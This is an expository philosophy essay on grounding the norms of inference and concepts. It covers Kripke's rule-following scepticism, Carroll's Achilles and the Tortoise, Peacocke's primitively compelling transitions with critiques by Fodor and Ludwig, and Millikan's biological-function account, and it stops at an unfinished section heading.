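# Grounding the norms of concepts and inference without function: primitively compelling transitions and rule-following

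## Norms of inference and the rule-following puzzle

Someone who believes that it is cold and wet can conclude that it is wet. Anyone who understands the two thoughts will agree that this step is correct, and that concluding "so it is windy" would be incorrect. A norm of inference is a standard for whether a step in thought, or transition, is correct. Philosophers of logic, mind and language disagree about what grounds these norms. They disagree most sharply about the simplest steps, because a thinker who takes one usually has no further reason to give for it.

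A thinker's step from "it is cold and wet" to "it is wet" raises three separate questions. The first is why she drew this conclusion. The answer will mention her schooling, her brain and perhaps the evolution of her species, and every fallacy she commits has the same sort of explanation. The second is what constitutes the step's correctness, meaning which facts make it true that the conclusion follows from the premise as she understands the words. The third is what justifies her in taking the step, so that she is not merely lucky to reach a truth. A complete causal explanation could leave the second and third questions unanswered.

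Logicians can explain what makes the inference from "p and q" to "q" correct. "And" stands for a truth function, a rule that determines the truth or falsity of a sentence from the truth or falsity of its parts, and "p and q" is true exactly when p and q are both true. So "q" cannot be false when "p and q" is true. This explanation assumes that a thinker's word "and" stands for that function. Suppose she instead meant a connective that works like "and" in every sentence she has considered so far and like "or" in all the others. Her past inferences would be the same, but her next new inference of this form could take her from a truth to a falsehood. The rule-following puzzle is the difficulty of finding out what makes it the case that she means the ordinary connective.

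### The pupil and the plus sign

Ludwig Wittgenstein posed the puzzle with an example in section 185 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher has trained a pupil to write out series of numbers on orders such as "+1" and "+2", and has tested him up to 1000. The teacher then asks him to continue the +2 series past 1000, and he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, since they fit what he is doing. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil may naturally understand the order as other people would understand an order to add 2 up to 1000, then 4 up to 2000, then 6 up to 3000.

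The teacher will want to say that he meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000. But he need not have thought of that step when he gave the order, and certainly not of every later one. He may reply that he meant the pupil to write the next number but one each time, and that all the steps follow from this. But Wittgenstein was asking just what follows from that sentence at a point nobody has yet reached.

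Saul Kripke built a sceptical argument from this material in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Verheggen points out in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that Kripke neither endorsed the argument nor claimed that his reading of Wittgenstein was accurate. Most commentators rejected it as a reading, but the argument's force does not depend on whether Wittgenstein held it.

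Suppose that a speaker has never added numbers greater than 56. She now meets 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have answered 5, because in the past she meant quus by "plus", and quus is this function:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57  
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever worked out fits this function as well as it fits addition. The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses, but he disputes whether her sign "+" ever stood for addition.

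He grants that his hypothesis is wild, but if it is false, some fact must make it false, and he asks her to produce that fact. It must meet two requirements. First, it must make it true that she meant addition and not quaddition, so it must determine the correct answer for every pair of numbers. Second, it must show how she is justified in answering 125, rather than just guessing. Almost everyone accepts the first requirement, which concerns what constitutes her meaning addition. Philosophers disagree about the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes readings on which the fact must place her under an obligation, must guide her as she answers, or must give her a justification that she can consciously consult.

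### Why the sceptic's conclusion is about facts

The sceptic questions whether any fact makes it true that she means addition by "+", not whether she can remember or prove it, and so grants her perfect recall and complete access to everything in her mind and behaviour that might bear on the matter. Miller (2024), in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, states the argument without mentioning knowledge. If she means addition by "+", then some fact about her mental life, her behavioural dispositions or her social history constitutes her meaning it. No such fact does, so she does not mean addition by "+". Kripke writes that even an omniscient being could not tell whether she meant plus or quus, but he calls this "merely a dramatic device". Such a being could not tell because there would be no fact to find. The worry that one might be dreaming is different, because one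 is either awake or asleep, whatever the evidence allows one to establish.

Hannah Ginsborg reads the argument differently. On her reading, the speaker cannot rule out that she meant quaddition, so she does not know that she ought to answer 125. Given the further premise that meaning something by a word requires knowing how one ought to use it, it follows that the speaker means nothing by the word. Miller defends the purely metaphysical version against Ginsborg. The difference matters for what would count as a reply, but both versions lead to the claim that the speaker does not mean addition.

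The sceptic starts with past meaning because he needs words that mean something now to state his case. But if no fact determines what a speaker meant yesterday, none determines what she means today, and the same argument applies to "green", "table" and "and" as well as "plus". Kripke thought this conclusion intolerable. He gave up the search for such a fact and appealed instead to agreement within a community of speakers.

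### What a speaker would say

The speaker could most obviously cite an instruction for adding two numbers, such as to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. The sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount", which agrees with counting except that it gives 5 wherever quus does. Any instruction she offers to explain "count" will contain words that can be reinterpreted in the same way.

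She might then point out, correctly, that addition is a simpler hypothesis about her past usage than quaddition. But she does not arrive at what she means by comparing hypotheses about her past usage. As Kripke and Crispin Wright both object, treating her understanding as the best explanation of her earlier answers would leave unexplained how she knows without inference that 125 fits.

The most widely discussed candidate is a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain conditions. A glass is fragile if it would shatter when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Likewise, the speaker was already disposed to say "125" if asked for 68 + 57, even before anyone asked her. On a dispositional account, for her to mean addition is for her to be disposed to give the sum. This account is attractive because a disposition extends beyond what she has actually done. Kripke raises three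 objections to it.

Her dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that she would die before taking them in, so she has no disposition to answer with their sum. The sceptic can redefine quaddition so that it agrees with addition wherever she has some disposition to answer and yields 5 everywhere else, and her dispositions then fit both functions. A defender of the dispositional view may idealise and say that she would give the sum if she had a large enough brain and lived long enough. Kripke answers that nobody has any idea what she would do then; she might go insane, or start following a quus-like rule. Stipulating that she would carry out her intentions for the large numbers does not help either, because what she intends is the point at issue.

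Simon Blackburn tried to defend the idealisation by arguing that a speaker can have dispositions she can never display, just as an ordinary glass would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian replies, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that the glass can break on Alpha Centauri while remaining just the object it is on Earth. The speaker, however, would need something like a brain the size of the universe. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody concludes that she has the ability to become world champion. This reply seems right, and it leaves the idealisation's defender without a reason to credit her with the missing dispositions.

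Some of a speaker's dispositions are dispositions to err. A speaker who regularly forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If what she means is determined by what she tends to say, then 28 is the correct value of the function she means, and she has made no mistake. Jared Warren (2020) proposes to count only normal situations, in which the speaker is clear-headed and nothing interferes with her thinking, and to require that the proportion of answers other than the sum tend towards zero as the number of queries grows. He describes these situations without using the notion of meaning, but a speaker could satisfy the description while meaning a quus-like function and getting it wrong nearly every time. To exclude her, it seems, the description would have to mention what she means.

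The third objection is that dispositions concern what she will do, while meaning bears on what she should do. Kripke writes, "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive," and he thinks almost all objections to dispositional accounts come down to this one. It is also the most contested of the three, since a number of philosophers doubt that meaning is normative in this sense. The objections from finitude and error do not assume that it is. They require only that some answers are correct given what she means and others are not, which someone who rejects all talk of semantic obligation can still accept.

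### Kripke's short way with primitive states

The speaker could still reply that meaning addition is a basic state of its own kind, which can't be analyzed in terms of anything else. Kripke, who spends about three pages on this reply, concedes that it "may in a sense be irrefutable" but calls it desperate. The state would belong to a finite mind yet settle infinitely many cases, which the mind has never gone through one by one. The speaker would also have to be aware of the state with some certainty, although it is not a sensation or anything else she could notice by introspection.

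These are complaints that such a state is hard to understand, and they do not show that it could not exist. Colin McGinn thought Kripke had assumed, without defending it, that talk of meaning has to reduce to talk of something else. Boghossian thought that Kripke needed to argue that irreducible meaning would be queer, and that he never did. The point applies to inference as well as to "plus". Many philosophers think that explanations of inference must stop at something basic, and anyone who stops there needs to explain why that basic thing is less mysterious than the state Kripke dismissed.

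### Achilles and the Tortoise

The need to stop somewhere is clearest in Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, published in *Mind* in 1895. The Tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid: (A) things that are equal to the same are equal to each other, and (B) the two sides of this triangle are equal to the same. He does not yet accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other, and he challenges Achilles to force him to accept it by logic. Achilles asks him to grant a further statement (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it, has Achilles write it down with the other premises, and asks why he must now accept Z. Achilles answers that if A and B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants that too, once Achilles has written it down as (D). Months later Achilles is still writing, after more than a thousand steps.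 According to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), whose introduction shares Carroll's title, the dialogue drew no reply in Carroll's lifetime but is now a classic text in the philosophy of logic.

The Tortoise turns every rule of inference into one more premise, and no number of premises amounts to drawing a conclusion. Someone who believes that it is cold and wet but hesitates to conclude that it is wet is not helped by also believing that if it is cold and wet, then it is wet. She now has to get to the conclusion from two beliefs instead of one. So the norm that makes the step correct cannot be another thing she believes and reasons from.

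Explaining "add" by "count" leads to the same kind of regress. A speaker who interprets one rule by another still has to apply the second rule, and an interpretation, in Wittgenstein's phrase, "hangs in the air along with what it interprets". The Tortoise doesn't doubt what the premises mean and asks only what obliges him to draw the conclusion, while Kripke's sceptic asks what makes the premises mean one thing rather than another. Boghossian connects the two regresses by arguing that if following a rule involves inferring what it requires in the present case, and inferring is itself rule-following, nobody could ever begin to do either.

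Wittgenstein concludes that "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". Sooner or later a person's reasons give out and she acts without them. Peter Winch drew a similar lesson from Carroll, quoted in Fandom's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, that learning to infer is learning to do something. It is hard to say what distinguishes doing this from mere habit. Wittgenstein asks what connects a signpost with his actions, and suggests that it may be his training to react to the sign in a particular way. An imagined objector protests that this gives only a causal connection, which explains how he came to go by the sign but not what going by it consists in. Wittgenstein replies that there is more to it, because a person goes by a signpost only in so far as there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. Whatever stops the regress cannot be another rule, and Kripke's objections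 suggest that it must also be more than a tendency to respond.

### Function and history, or the thinker's present states

Philosophers tend to try to meet that requirement in one of two ways. Some appeal to function and history. For Ruth Millikan, a standard of correctness comes from what a mechanism is for, and that depends on which effects led to the selection or reproduction of earlier mechanisms of its kind. A mechanism can fail, even often, to do what it is for, so an account like hers, unlike a simple dispositional account, allows for error.

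Others look to the thinker's present states. Christopher Peacocke appeals to transitions that a thinker finds compelling without having inferred them from anything else or treating their correctness as answerable to anything else. Ginsborg appeals to a thinker's sense, not based on recognising a rule, that a response is appropriate to what came before. On such views, a thinker's history may explain how she came to be in these states, but it does not supply the standard of correctness.

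Accounts that do not appeal to function raise three questions. First, what makes a basic step correct, and what justifies a thinker in taking it? Second, can these accounts distinguish addition from quaddition, and "and" from its deviant rivals, where an appeal to dispositions failed? Third, could norms of the same kind apply to a trained model, such as a neural network that has learned to add from examples, or does it only have tendencies that people find convenient to call right and wrong?

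## Peacocke's account of concepts through primitively compelling transitions

Christopher Peacocke's account of basic steps, in *A Study of Concepts* (1992), begins with the concepts that occur in them. He uses "concept" to mean a constituent of a thought, so the thought that it is cold and wet contains the concepts cold, wet and conjunction. Roughly, he proposes that having the concept of conjunction consists in finding a few steps compelling. Those steps determine what "and" contributes to the truth of a thought, and that contribution determines which steps involving "and" are correct.

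### When two concepts differ

Peacocke distinguishes concepts using a test from the logician Gottlob Frege. Concepts C and D are distinct if and only if there are two complete thoughts that differ at most in that one has C in one or more places where the other has D, and one of the thoughts is potentially informative while the other is not. Rives (2005), in *Concepts*, uses Frege's example. The thought that the morning star is the morning star is uninformative, but the thought that the morning star is the evening star could be informative to someone who has both concepts. So the two concepts are distinct, although both pick out Venus. By the same test, "now" and "6 o'clock" express different concepts, even at 6 o'clock.

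Peacocke never defines "potentially informative". In *Blueprint for a Science of Mind*, a long critical notice of the book, Ludwig (1994) suggests that a thought is uninformative if anyone who entertains it must recognise it as true. On this reading, a difference between two concepts always consists in something a thinker could fail to realise. Concepts are also distinct from mental representations. As Rives explains, two people can share the concept city while one represents it with a mental predicate like "is a city" and the other with "is a metropolis".

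Jerry Fodor criticises the test in *Unpacking a dog*, his review of Peacocke's book. He imagines a man called Jones who blew himself up because nobody had told him that whatever is inflammable is flammable. This would have been news to Jones, yet the two words are synonyms and should express one concept. The natural reply is that Jones was ignorant about a word. Ludwig points out that a sentence can be informative because of what people associate with its words beyond their sense, but a thought has no words and so can't be informative in this way. Fodor notes that Peacocke, in a different context, limits a claim to people who fully understand a word and any synonyms they acquire. But he doubts that Peacocke means to limit the test in this way, since that would take the notion of synonymy for granted.

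Fodor has another case that does not depend on a misunderstood word. Someone who is sure that John understands that bachelors are bachelors might still wonder whether John understands that bachelors are unmarried men. If *bachelor* and *unmarried man* are one concept, the test gives the wrong result. But Peacocke can say that they are two, since he distinguishes concepts finely enough to separate *circular* from the geometer's definition of a circle. Fodor himself writes in *Having Concepts* (2004) that he knows of no reason to think the concept *unmarried* is part of the concept *bachelor*. Fodor is right that the test can't define sameness of meaning from scratch, but Peacocke uses it mainly to identify his subject, and he has other means of saying what particular concepts are.

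### From a concept to what it takes to have it

Those means rest on what Peacocke calls the Principle of Dependence. According to this principle, there is nothing more to the nature of a concept than a correct account of grasping it determines, where grasping a concept is being able to have beliefs and other attitudes whose contents contain it. To find out what conjunction is, one should therefore ask what a thinker must do, or be disposed to do, in order to think conjunctive thoughts. Peacocke's answers for particular concepts take this form:

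Concept F is the unique concept C to possess which a thinker must meet condition A(C).

Here "C" is a variable ranging over concepts, and A(C) is the possession condition, which describes a role the concept plays in the thinker's mental life. As Ludwig spells out the form, F is the only concept C such that, necessarily, a thinker possesses C if and only if she meets A(C). Similarly, one could describe the bishop in chess as the only piece that moves in a certain way, without using the word "bishop".

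A theorist could fill in this form trivially by saying that to possess the concept of conjunction, a thinker must have the concept of conjunction. Peacocke therefore bars the theorist from using the concept F, as the concept F, inside the attitudes that the condition ascribes to the thinker. For example, the condition can't require her to believe that a conjunction is true just when both its parts are, because only someone who already has the concept could believe that. The theorist may still use the word elsewhere in the condition. Ludwig concludes that Peacocke is trying to explain possession of a concept without presupposing it, and is not trying to reduce the concept to something else.

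Peacocke adds that possession conditions can't all refer to the thinker's other concepts, because we would then have to explain what it is to have those. For any concept not explicitly defined in terms of others, the account of mastering it must at some point mention abilities or relations that don't require the thinker to conceptualise anything.

### The possession condition for conjunction

Conjunction, on this account, is the concept C to possess which a thinker must find transitions of the following forms primitively compelling, and must do so because they are of these forms:

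from the two premises p and q, to p C q  
from p C q, to p  
from p C q, to q

Logicians call the first an introduction rule, since the connective appears only in its conclusion, and the other two elimination rules. Peacocke defines "primitively compelling" in three clauses:

1. The thinker finds the transitions compelling.
2. She does not find them compelling because she has inferred them from other premises or principles.
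3. To possess the concept C, she does not need to take the correctness of the transitions as answerable to anything else.

The second clause excludes steps that a thinker relies on because she has derived them. Someone who has learned why the digit test for nine works immediately infers "4,581 is divisible by 9" from "the digits of 4,581 add up to 18", but she finds this step compelling because of the proof. The clause also helps the account avoid the regress in Lewis Carroll's story of the Tortoise, since a thinker who has the concept of conjunction takes the listed steps without first accepting a further premise licensing them.

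The third clause excludes steps that are immediate but that the thinker must be ready to check. An experienced mechanic may hear an engine and judge, without inference, that a bearing has worn out. But if she held to this judgement whatever she found on opening the engine, she would not have the concept of a worn bearing. There is no comparable check on the step from "it is cold and wet" to "it is wet".

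The thinker must also find the steps compelling because of their form. Someone who believes that it is always wet will conclude "it is wet" from "it is cold and wet", but this is no evidence that she grasps "and". Fodor imagines a disease called conjunctivitis, whose victims accept a conjunction if and only if they accept both its parts. The requirement about form excludes such cases and extends the condition to thoughts p and q that the thinker has never considered.

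Fodor doubts that Peacocke has any suitable notion of form. The logical form of an inference is what remains when letters replace everything except logical words like "and", so a thinker who accepts the inference because of its logical form already has the concept of conjunction. Its syntactic form is a pattern of signs, and signs don't make an inference valid apart from what they mean. Ludwig similarly worries that a thinker would need at least a general concept of a connective to recognise a step as having one of the listed forms. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* (2001) makes the same charge of circularity against *A Study of Concepts* and also questions whether primitively compelling transitions are psychologically real.

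Peacocke's best reply is to read "because" causally. A key turns a lock because of its shape, though nothing in the key represents that shape. Likewise, the structure of a thinker's thoughts could explain why she finds a step compelling, even if she has no concept of that structure. Fodor considers this reading and objects that a mere reflex would satisfy it. But the first clause requires the thinker to find the step compelling, which is more than undergoing it. This answer to Fodor relies heavily on the word "compelling", which Peacocke leaves unexplained. As Ludwig complains, Peacocke's three clauses mostly explain "primitively".

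### From compelling steps to a truth table

The account so far describes only a thinker's psychology. To connect this to truth, Peacocke needs a determination theory, a rule that derives a concept's semantic value from its possession condition, together with the world where needed. A concept's semantic value is what it contributes to the truth or falsity of a thought. In general, the theory assigns semantic values that make the belief-forming practices mentioned in the possession condition correct. The semantic value of conjunction is the truth function that makes the three listed transitions truth-preserving under every assignment of truth values to p and q, so that they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion.

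Two thoughts can be true or false in four combinations. A truth function gives their compound one of two values for each combination, so there are sixteen candidate functions.

Suppose first that p and q are both true. Both premises of the introduction rule are then true, so its conclusion, p C q, must be true. This fixes the first row of the table and leaves eight candidates. The rule does not constrain the other rows, where at least one of its premises is false.

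Next, take the transition from p C q to p. When p is false, the conclusion is false, so the premise p C q must be false too. This fixes the two rows where p is false. The two remaining candidates are the ordinary function for "and" and a function that makes p C q true whenever p is true.

We can decide between them using the transition from p C q to q. When p is true and q is false, the conclusion q is false, so p C q must be false too. This rule also requires p C q to be false when p and q are both false, but the other elimination rule already requires this.

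| p | q | p C q | What fixes the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | the step from p and q to p C q |
| true | false | false | the step from p C q to q |
| false | true | false | the step from p C q to p |
| false | false | false | either step from p C q |

Peacocke needs all three rules. The two elimination rules alone would also preserve truth under a function that makes every compound false, because an inference can't lead from truth to falsehood if its premise is never true. The introduction rule alone would also preserve truth under the function for "or".

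A possession condition can also fail this test by determining a function other than the one the concept stands for, in which case, as Ludwig notes, the proposed condition is wrong. Some rules, such as those for Arthur Prior's invented connective "tonk", determine no function at all. The derivation also requires that the steps preserve truth under every assignment. If they only had to preserve truth in the combinations of truth values a thinker had so far encountered, a row of the truth table might be left undetermined. For conjunction, "every assignment" covers only four cases, but a possession condition for addition would have to settle infinitely many.

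### Concepts that apply to what one sees

Few concepts have a semantic value as simple as a truth table. For the concept red, Peacocke appeals to a thinker's experiences. To possess the concept, she must, roughly, be disposed to judge "that is C" of something she is looking at, where C is the concept in question, when her visual experience presents the object as red and she takes the circumstances to be normal. She must also be able to judge that an object she can't see, such as a book in the next room, is red. Peacocke's conditions for the concept square likewise have one clause for perceived objects and another for judgements made in other circumstances.

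The word "red" can appear in this condition without making it circular, because the theorist uses it to say what the thinker responds to, not to ascribe to her a belief that something is red. A child could meet the perceptual part without first having any thought about redness.

The determination theory now uses the world as well as the possession condition to assign a semantic value, here a property that objects can have, which makes the thinker's judgements of the form "that is C" correct. Ludwig objects that requiring all of these judgements to be true is too strong. If she sees a white wall under a red lamp, she may have good reason to believe that it is red, and a theory that had to make her belief true would count the wall as red. He suggests requiring only that the judgements be rational, which is more plausible but makes it harder to tell which value the theory assigns. The theory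 then gives a single answer only if the concept's role in the thinker's life leaves just one assignment on which she is rational. The truth table shows that this holds for conjunction. Ludwig finds it extremely implausible for most other concepts, and says that Peacocke gives no argument for it.

Fodor objects to any use of recognition. His example is an invented species, the night-flying bluebird, which a person might best recognise by the song it sings after dark. But blue things are easiest to recognise in daylight, so someone who can recognise blue things and night-fliers in good conditions may still be unable to recognise night-flying bluebirds. Fodor takes this to show that recognitional abilities can't constitute concepts, because they don't combine as concepts do. Peacocke could answer that only simple concepts need recognitional conditions of their own, while having a complex concept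 consists in having its parts and understanding how they combine. A thinker could then understand "night-flying bluebird" without being able to recognise one.

Peacocke also uses primitively compelling judgements in his account of the concept of belief. To have this concept, a thinker must find the thought that she believes that p primitively compelling whenever she consciously believes that p and the question comes up, and she must find it so because she has that conscious belief. Peacocke states the condition with a variable R in place of "believes", to avoid presupposing the concept. The thinker moves to this judgement from her conscious belief, not from another judgement about herself.

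### Where the norm comes from

On this view, a step involving "and" is correct because it preserves truth, given the semantic value of conjunction. That semantic value is whatever truth function makes the three constitutive steps correct. The account is not circular, because the theorist identifies these steps by their place in the thinker's psychology, without first assuming that they are valid, and then works out which truth function makes them valid.

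Once Peacocke has the function, it determines whether steps he did not use to find it are correct. The step from "p and q" to "q and p" is correct, though not on the list, while the step from "p" to "p and q" is incorrect because it fails when q is false. A tired thinker who concludes "not p" from "not both p and q" makes a mistake, however compelling she finds the step, since p might be true and q false. So she can be disposed to reason badly with "and" without changing what she means by it, which a simple dispositional account cannot allow.

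The three constitutive steps can't be incorrect, although a thinker can fail to appreciate an instance of one of them. Fodor points out that someone may grasp modus ponens, the step from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", and still miss an instance with a premise half a million words long. A possession condition therefore has to make allowance for long or obscure cases, and Kripke's objections to idealised dispositions apply to any such allowance.

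This explanation includes nothing about selection, learning or design. Two people who find the three steps primitively compelling because of their form have the same concept, and the same steps are correct for both, whatever their histories. Peacocke also argues against teleological theories, which he thinks assign thoughts a reduced content.

### Does the third clause already contain a norm?

Peacocke devotes a chapter to showing that these norms are compatible with naturalism. He takes naturalism to require that every explanation of an event is causal and that every truth supervenes on purely descriptive truths, which means roughly that no truth can differ unless some descriptive truth differs too. He starts from the claim that a thinker finds certain transitions primitively compelling as a result of certain causes. He says this claim is "naturalistically kosher" and not normative. The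 determination theory then supplies the semantic value, and with it standards of correctness.

Ludwig objects to the starting point. The third clause says that the thinker *need* not treat the step as answerable to anything else. She might fail to treat it so out of carelessness, but if she need not, Ludwig infers, the step must be correct in virtue of its form alone. Calling a step primitively compelling would then partly mean calling it valid, so Peacocke couldn't use the notion as a purely descriptive starting point. If the notion is instead purely psychological, Ludwig asks why steps with this property should be valid. He suspects that Peacocke wants "to have his cake and eat it too".

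However, the clause has a weaker reading. Peacocke writes that *for possession of the concept* the thinker does not need to take the steps as answerable to anything else. This can be read as a claim about what having the concept requires, like the claim that someone can have the concept *and* without being able to spell the word. Read this way, it doesn't imply that the steps are valid. The clause mentions possession of C while stating what possession of C requires, which is awkward, but it can be read as an instruction to the theorist not to require also that the thinker check these steps against something else. It also doesn't break Peacocke's rule against circularity, which only bars the concept from the thinker's own attitudes.

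On this reading, the determination theory has to answer Ludwig's other question. The constitutive steps are valid because a semantic value is, by definition, what makes them valid. Ludwig recommends that Peacocke build a conceptual link to validity or knowledge into the notion of primitive compellingness. The reply also uses a conceptual link, but places it between possession conditions and semantic values, so the psychology remains descriptive. Peacocke isn't trying to define correctness in non-normative terms, so he can allow that the link uses a normative notion. But he needs a reason for assigning semantic values by this rule. Someone else might assign whatever value makes most of a thinker's habitual inferences come out true, and Peacocke can't rule that out by appealing to her psychology, which is the same under either rule.

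Ludwig's further argument is harder to answer. Peacocke presumably reached his theory by finding certain judgements about concepts compelling. If finding a judgement compelling is not a way of recognising that it is true, Ludwig says, the theory "rests on air". Peacocke could reply that these judgements are constitutive of the concept of a concept, and that the determination theory therefore makes them correct, but he would then be using the theory to defend itself.

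### How much possession conditions explain

Fodor rejects the Principle of Dependence itself. He supposes that Descartes, Hume or Mill would have identified a concept by saying what it is a concept of. A theory of the concept dog would then have to explain what makes it represent dogs, and listing what people who have the concept can do would not explain this. Fodor thinks this older approach was right, and that having the concept dog is simply being able to think about dogs.

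Peacocke's account includes representation through his determination theory, which explains how a concept gets its semantic value. He identifies meeting a concept's possession condition with knowing what it is for something to be that value. He uses this to explain why thinkers can recombine their concepts, which Gareth Evans had called the Generality Constraint. If a thinker can think that Fido is a dog, she knows what it is for any suitable object to be a dog, so if she can also think about Rex, she can think that Rex is a dog. But Ludwig observes that this explanation needs only the identification of possession with this knowledge, and would work even if nobody could state a non-circular possession condition. It shows that possession can explain something, but not that Peacocke's particular conditions do. Peacocke gives reference and truth a deeper explanatory role in understanding in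 his later book, *Truly Understood*, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

Fodor's more damaging complaint concerns which steps belong in a possession condition. Someone who has the concept dog can infer that a dog bath is a bath for dogs, but she could have the concept without ever thinking about dog baths. Even the step from "it is a dog" to "it is an animal" may not be essential. Hilary Putnam pointed out that dogs might turn out to be Martian robots, and Fodor says that someone could then fully grasp the concept and reject the step. Peacocke needs to separate steps that constitute a concept from steps that merely rely on beliefs about the world. Fodor, following W. V. Quine, doubts that anyone can draw this distinction.

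The truth table for conjunction doesn't determine which steps are constitutive of the concept. Conjunction looks like the safest case for Peacocke because three simple steps settle the whole table, but other sets of steps settle it too. If we replace the step from p C q to q with the step from p C q to q C p and keep the other two, the same four rows follow. Peacocke would therefore have to find out which steps a thinker takes without deriving them from others and must find compelling to have the concept at all.

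Rives thinks that Fodor and Peacocke differ partly because Fodor wants a theory of concepts for psychological explanation, while Peacocke wants one for an account of reasons and knowledge. He defends the distinction that Fodor rejects, arguing that Quine's case against it is inadequate and that positing it is part of explanatory psychology. This would help Peacocke with the problem of which steps to list, but it would count against his view of how philosophy and psychology are related. Peacocke holds that a psychologist's task concerning a concept is not fully formulated until a philosopher has supplied its possession condition. If Rives is right, the philosopher may need results from psychology before supplying that condition.

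## Millikan's alternative, norms from biological function

On Peacocke's account, a thinker's history is irrelevant to whether her inferences are correct. For Ruth Millikan, the standard of correctness comes from that history, including the history of the thinker's ancestors. Pumping blood is the heart's function because earlier hearts, by pumping blood, helped animals leave descendants with hearts. A diseased heart that pumps badly therefore fails at its function, and Millikan argues that a thinker who gets a sum wrong fails in the same sense.

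### Proper functions

Millikan calls what an item is for its proper function. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, quote her rough definition, on which an item A has the proper function F if one of two conditions holds:

1. A is a reproduction, such as a copy or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that performed F partly because of the properties A shares with them, and A exists because they performed it.
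2. A is the product of a device that itself has the proper function F, and that in its circumstances normally performs F by producing an item like A.

A heart has the function of pumping blood under condition 1, which makes this a direct function in Millikan's terms. Hearts have always thumped too, but thumping isn't a function of the heart because the noise didn't help produce more hearts. A function under condition 2 is derived. For example, a chameleon inherits a mechanism that hides it by matching its skin to its surroundings, so the pattern on its skin has the derived function of hiding it, even if no chameleon has displayed that exact pattern before.

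An item can have a function that it never performs, because neither condition mentions what the item itself does. A heart too diseased to pump still has the function of pumping. Failure can even be the usual outcome. Very few sperm reach an egg, but a sperm's tail still has the function of getting it there, since only the sperm that reached eggs passed their tails on. The philosopher Robert Cummins, by contrast, defined a function as whatever an item actually contributes to the capacities of a larger system, which means that nothing can fail to perform its function.

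Millikan also speaks of "biological purposes", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* takes as a metaphor, since she does not attribute intentions to nature. According to the entry, defenders of such theories regard functional norms as descriptive. Saying that a heart is malfunctioning does not mean that it has violated an obligation, and without further premises it does not imply anything about what anyone ought to do.

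### What a bee dance represents

A honeybee that has found nectar dances in the hive. The angle of her dance from the vertical matches the angle between the nectar and the sun, and the bees that watch her fly in the direction it indicates. One mechanism produces the dance, and another, which Millikan calls its consumer, uses it. Each has helped bees survive only because the other worked too.

The watching bees need nectar at the place indicated, but they also need oxygen, moderate weather and a clear route. A full explanation of how earlier dances led bees to food would include all of these, yet the dance represents only the nectar, because dances vary systematically with the location of nectar and not with the supply of oxygen. If the nectar lies ten degrees further from the sun, the dance must tilt ten degrees further from the vertical. Millikan calls this correspondence a mapping rule.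 The content of a dance is the condition that the mapping rule pairs with it. The relevant rule is the one that explains, in the same way each time, how most of the dances that succeeded in the past got bees to nectar.

A dance can therefore be false even when it happens to help. In *A Bet With Peacocke*, Millikan imagines bees that follow a mistaken dance but find nectar anyway, because they come across it on the way or a strong wind blows them to it. Even if ancestral bees sometimes found food by such accidents, this does not explain why bees dance, so it does not affect what a dance represents.

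### The hoverfly and the quoverfly

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, uses biological purposes to answer Kripke's sceptic. She says that to mean to follow a rule is to have the purpose of following it, and an answer is right or wrong according to whether it achieves that purpose. A speaker can't represent all her purposes to herself without restarting the regress of interpretations, so some must be unexpressed. Millikan proposes that these are biological.

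Her example is the male hoverfly, which hovers in one place and darts after passing females. He does not fly towards a female but turns and accelerates along a line that will intercept her. Females are all about the same size, so he first detects them at about 0.7 metres. They cruise at about 8 metres per second, and he accelerates at 30 to 35 metres per second squared. With these quantities roughly constant, the biologists Collett and Land found, the turn he needs depends only on the image on his retina:

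turn = angle of the image − one tenth of its angular velocity ± 180°

If the image is 60° off centre and moving at 100° per second, the rule gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, a turn of 130°. Millikan calls this the proximal hoverfly rule because it concerns a stimulus at the fly's body. The male fly presumably has no representation of the rule. He has inherited a mechanism that exists because it produced turns in his ancestors that conformed to the rule and so brought males and females together.

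Suppose that no male has ever met an image moving in a certain direction at between 500° and 510° per second. Under the quoverfly rule, the fly rests in that case and otherwise turns as the hoverfly rule requires. Every past successful turn fits both rules. But Millikan argues that only conformity to the hoverfly rule explains the successes, because the clause about resting can be dropped without weakening the explanation. Similarly, a red, fur-lined coat keeps its wearer warm because of its lining, not its colour.

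She then changes the example so that all normal hoverflies have a blind spot for images moving at those speeds and rest when one appears. Their dispositions now fit the quoverfly rule exactly, so a simple dispositional account would imply that they follow it. On Millikan's account, they fail to conform to the hoverfly rule, since resting at those speeds never helped an ancestor to mate. Her account thus separates what a creature tends to do from what would be correct, as Kripke's objection from error requires.

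Millikan admits to assuming that the rule with the extra clause really is more complicated than the hoverfly rule. This assumption rests on a distinction between natural properties and artificial ones constructed like "quus". It seems legitimate here, because Kripke's sceptic lets the speaker cite any fact, including facts about which properties are natural. Kripke and Wright rejected the appeal to simplicity that treats the simpler rule as a better hypothesis about past behaviour, but Millikan isn't making that appeal.

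But Millikan's account relies heavily on the assumption that some generalisations are more natural than others. Even in the case of the blind spot, a rule that didn't cover the missing speeds would fit every successful turn. We can learn from history which turns helped the mechanism survive, but Millikan also needs the assumption to get from those turns to a rule for new cases.

### Inference as a means to truth

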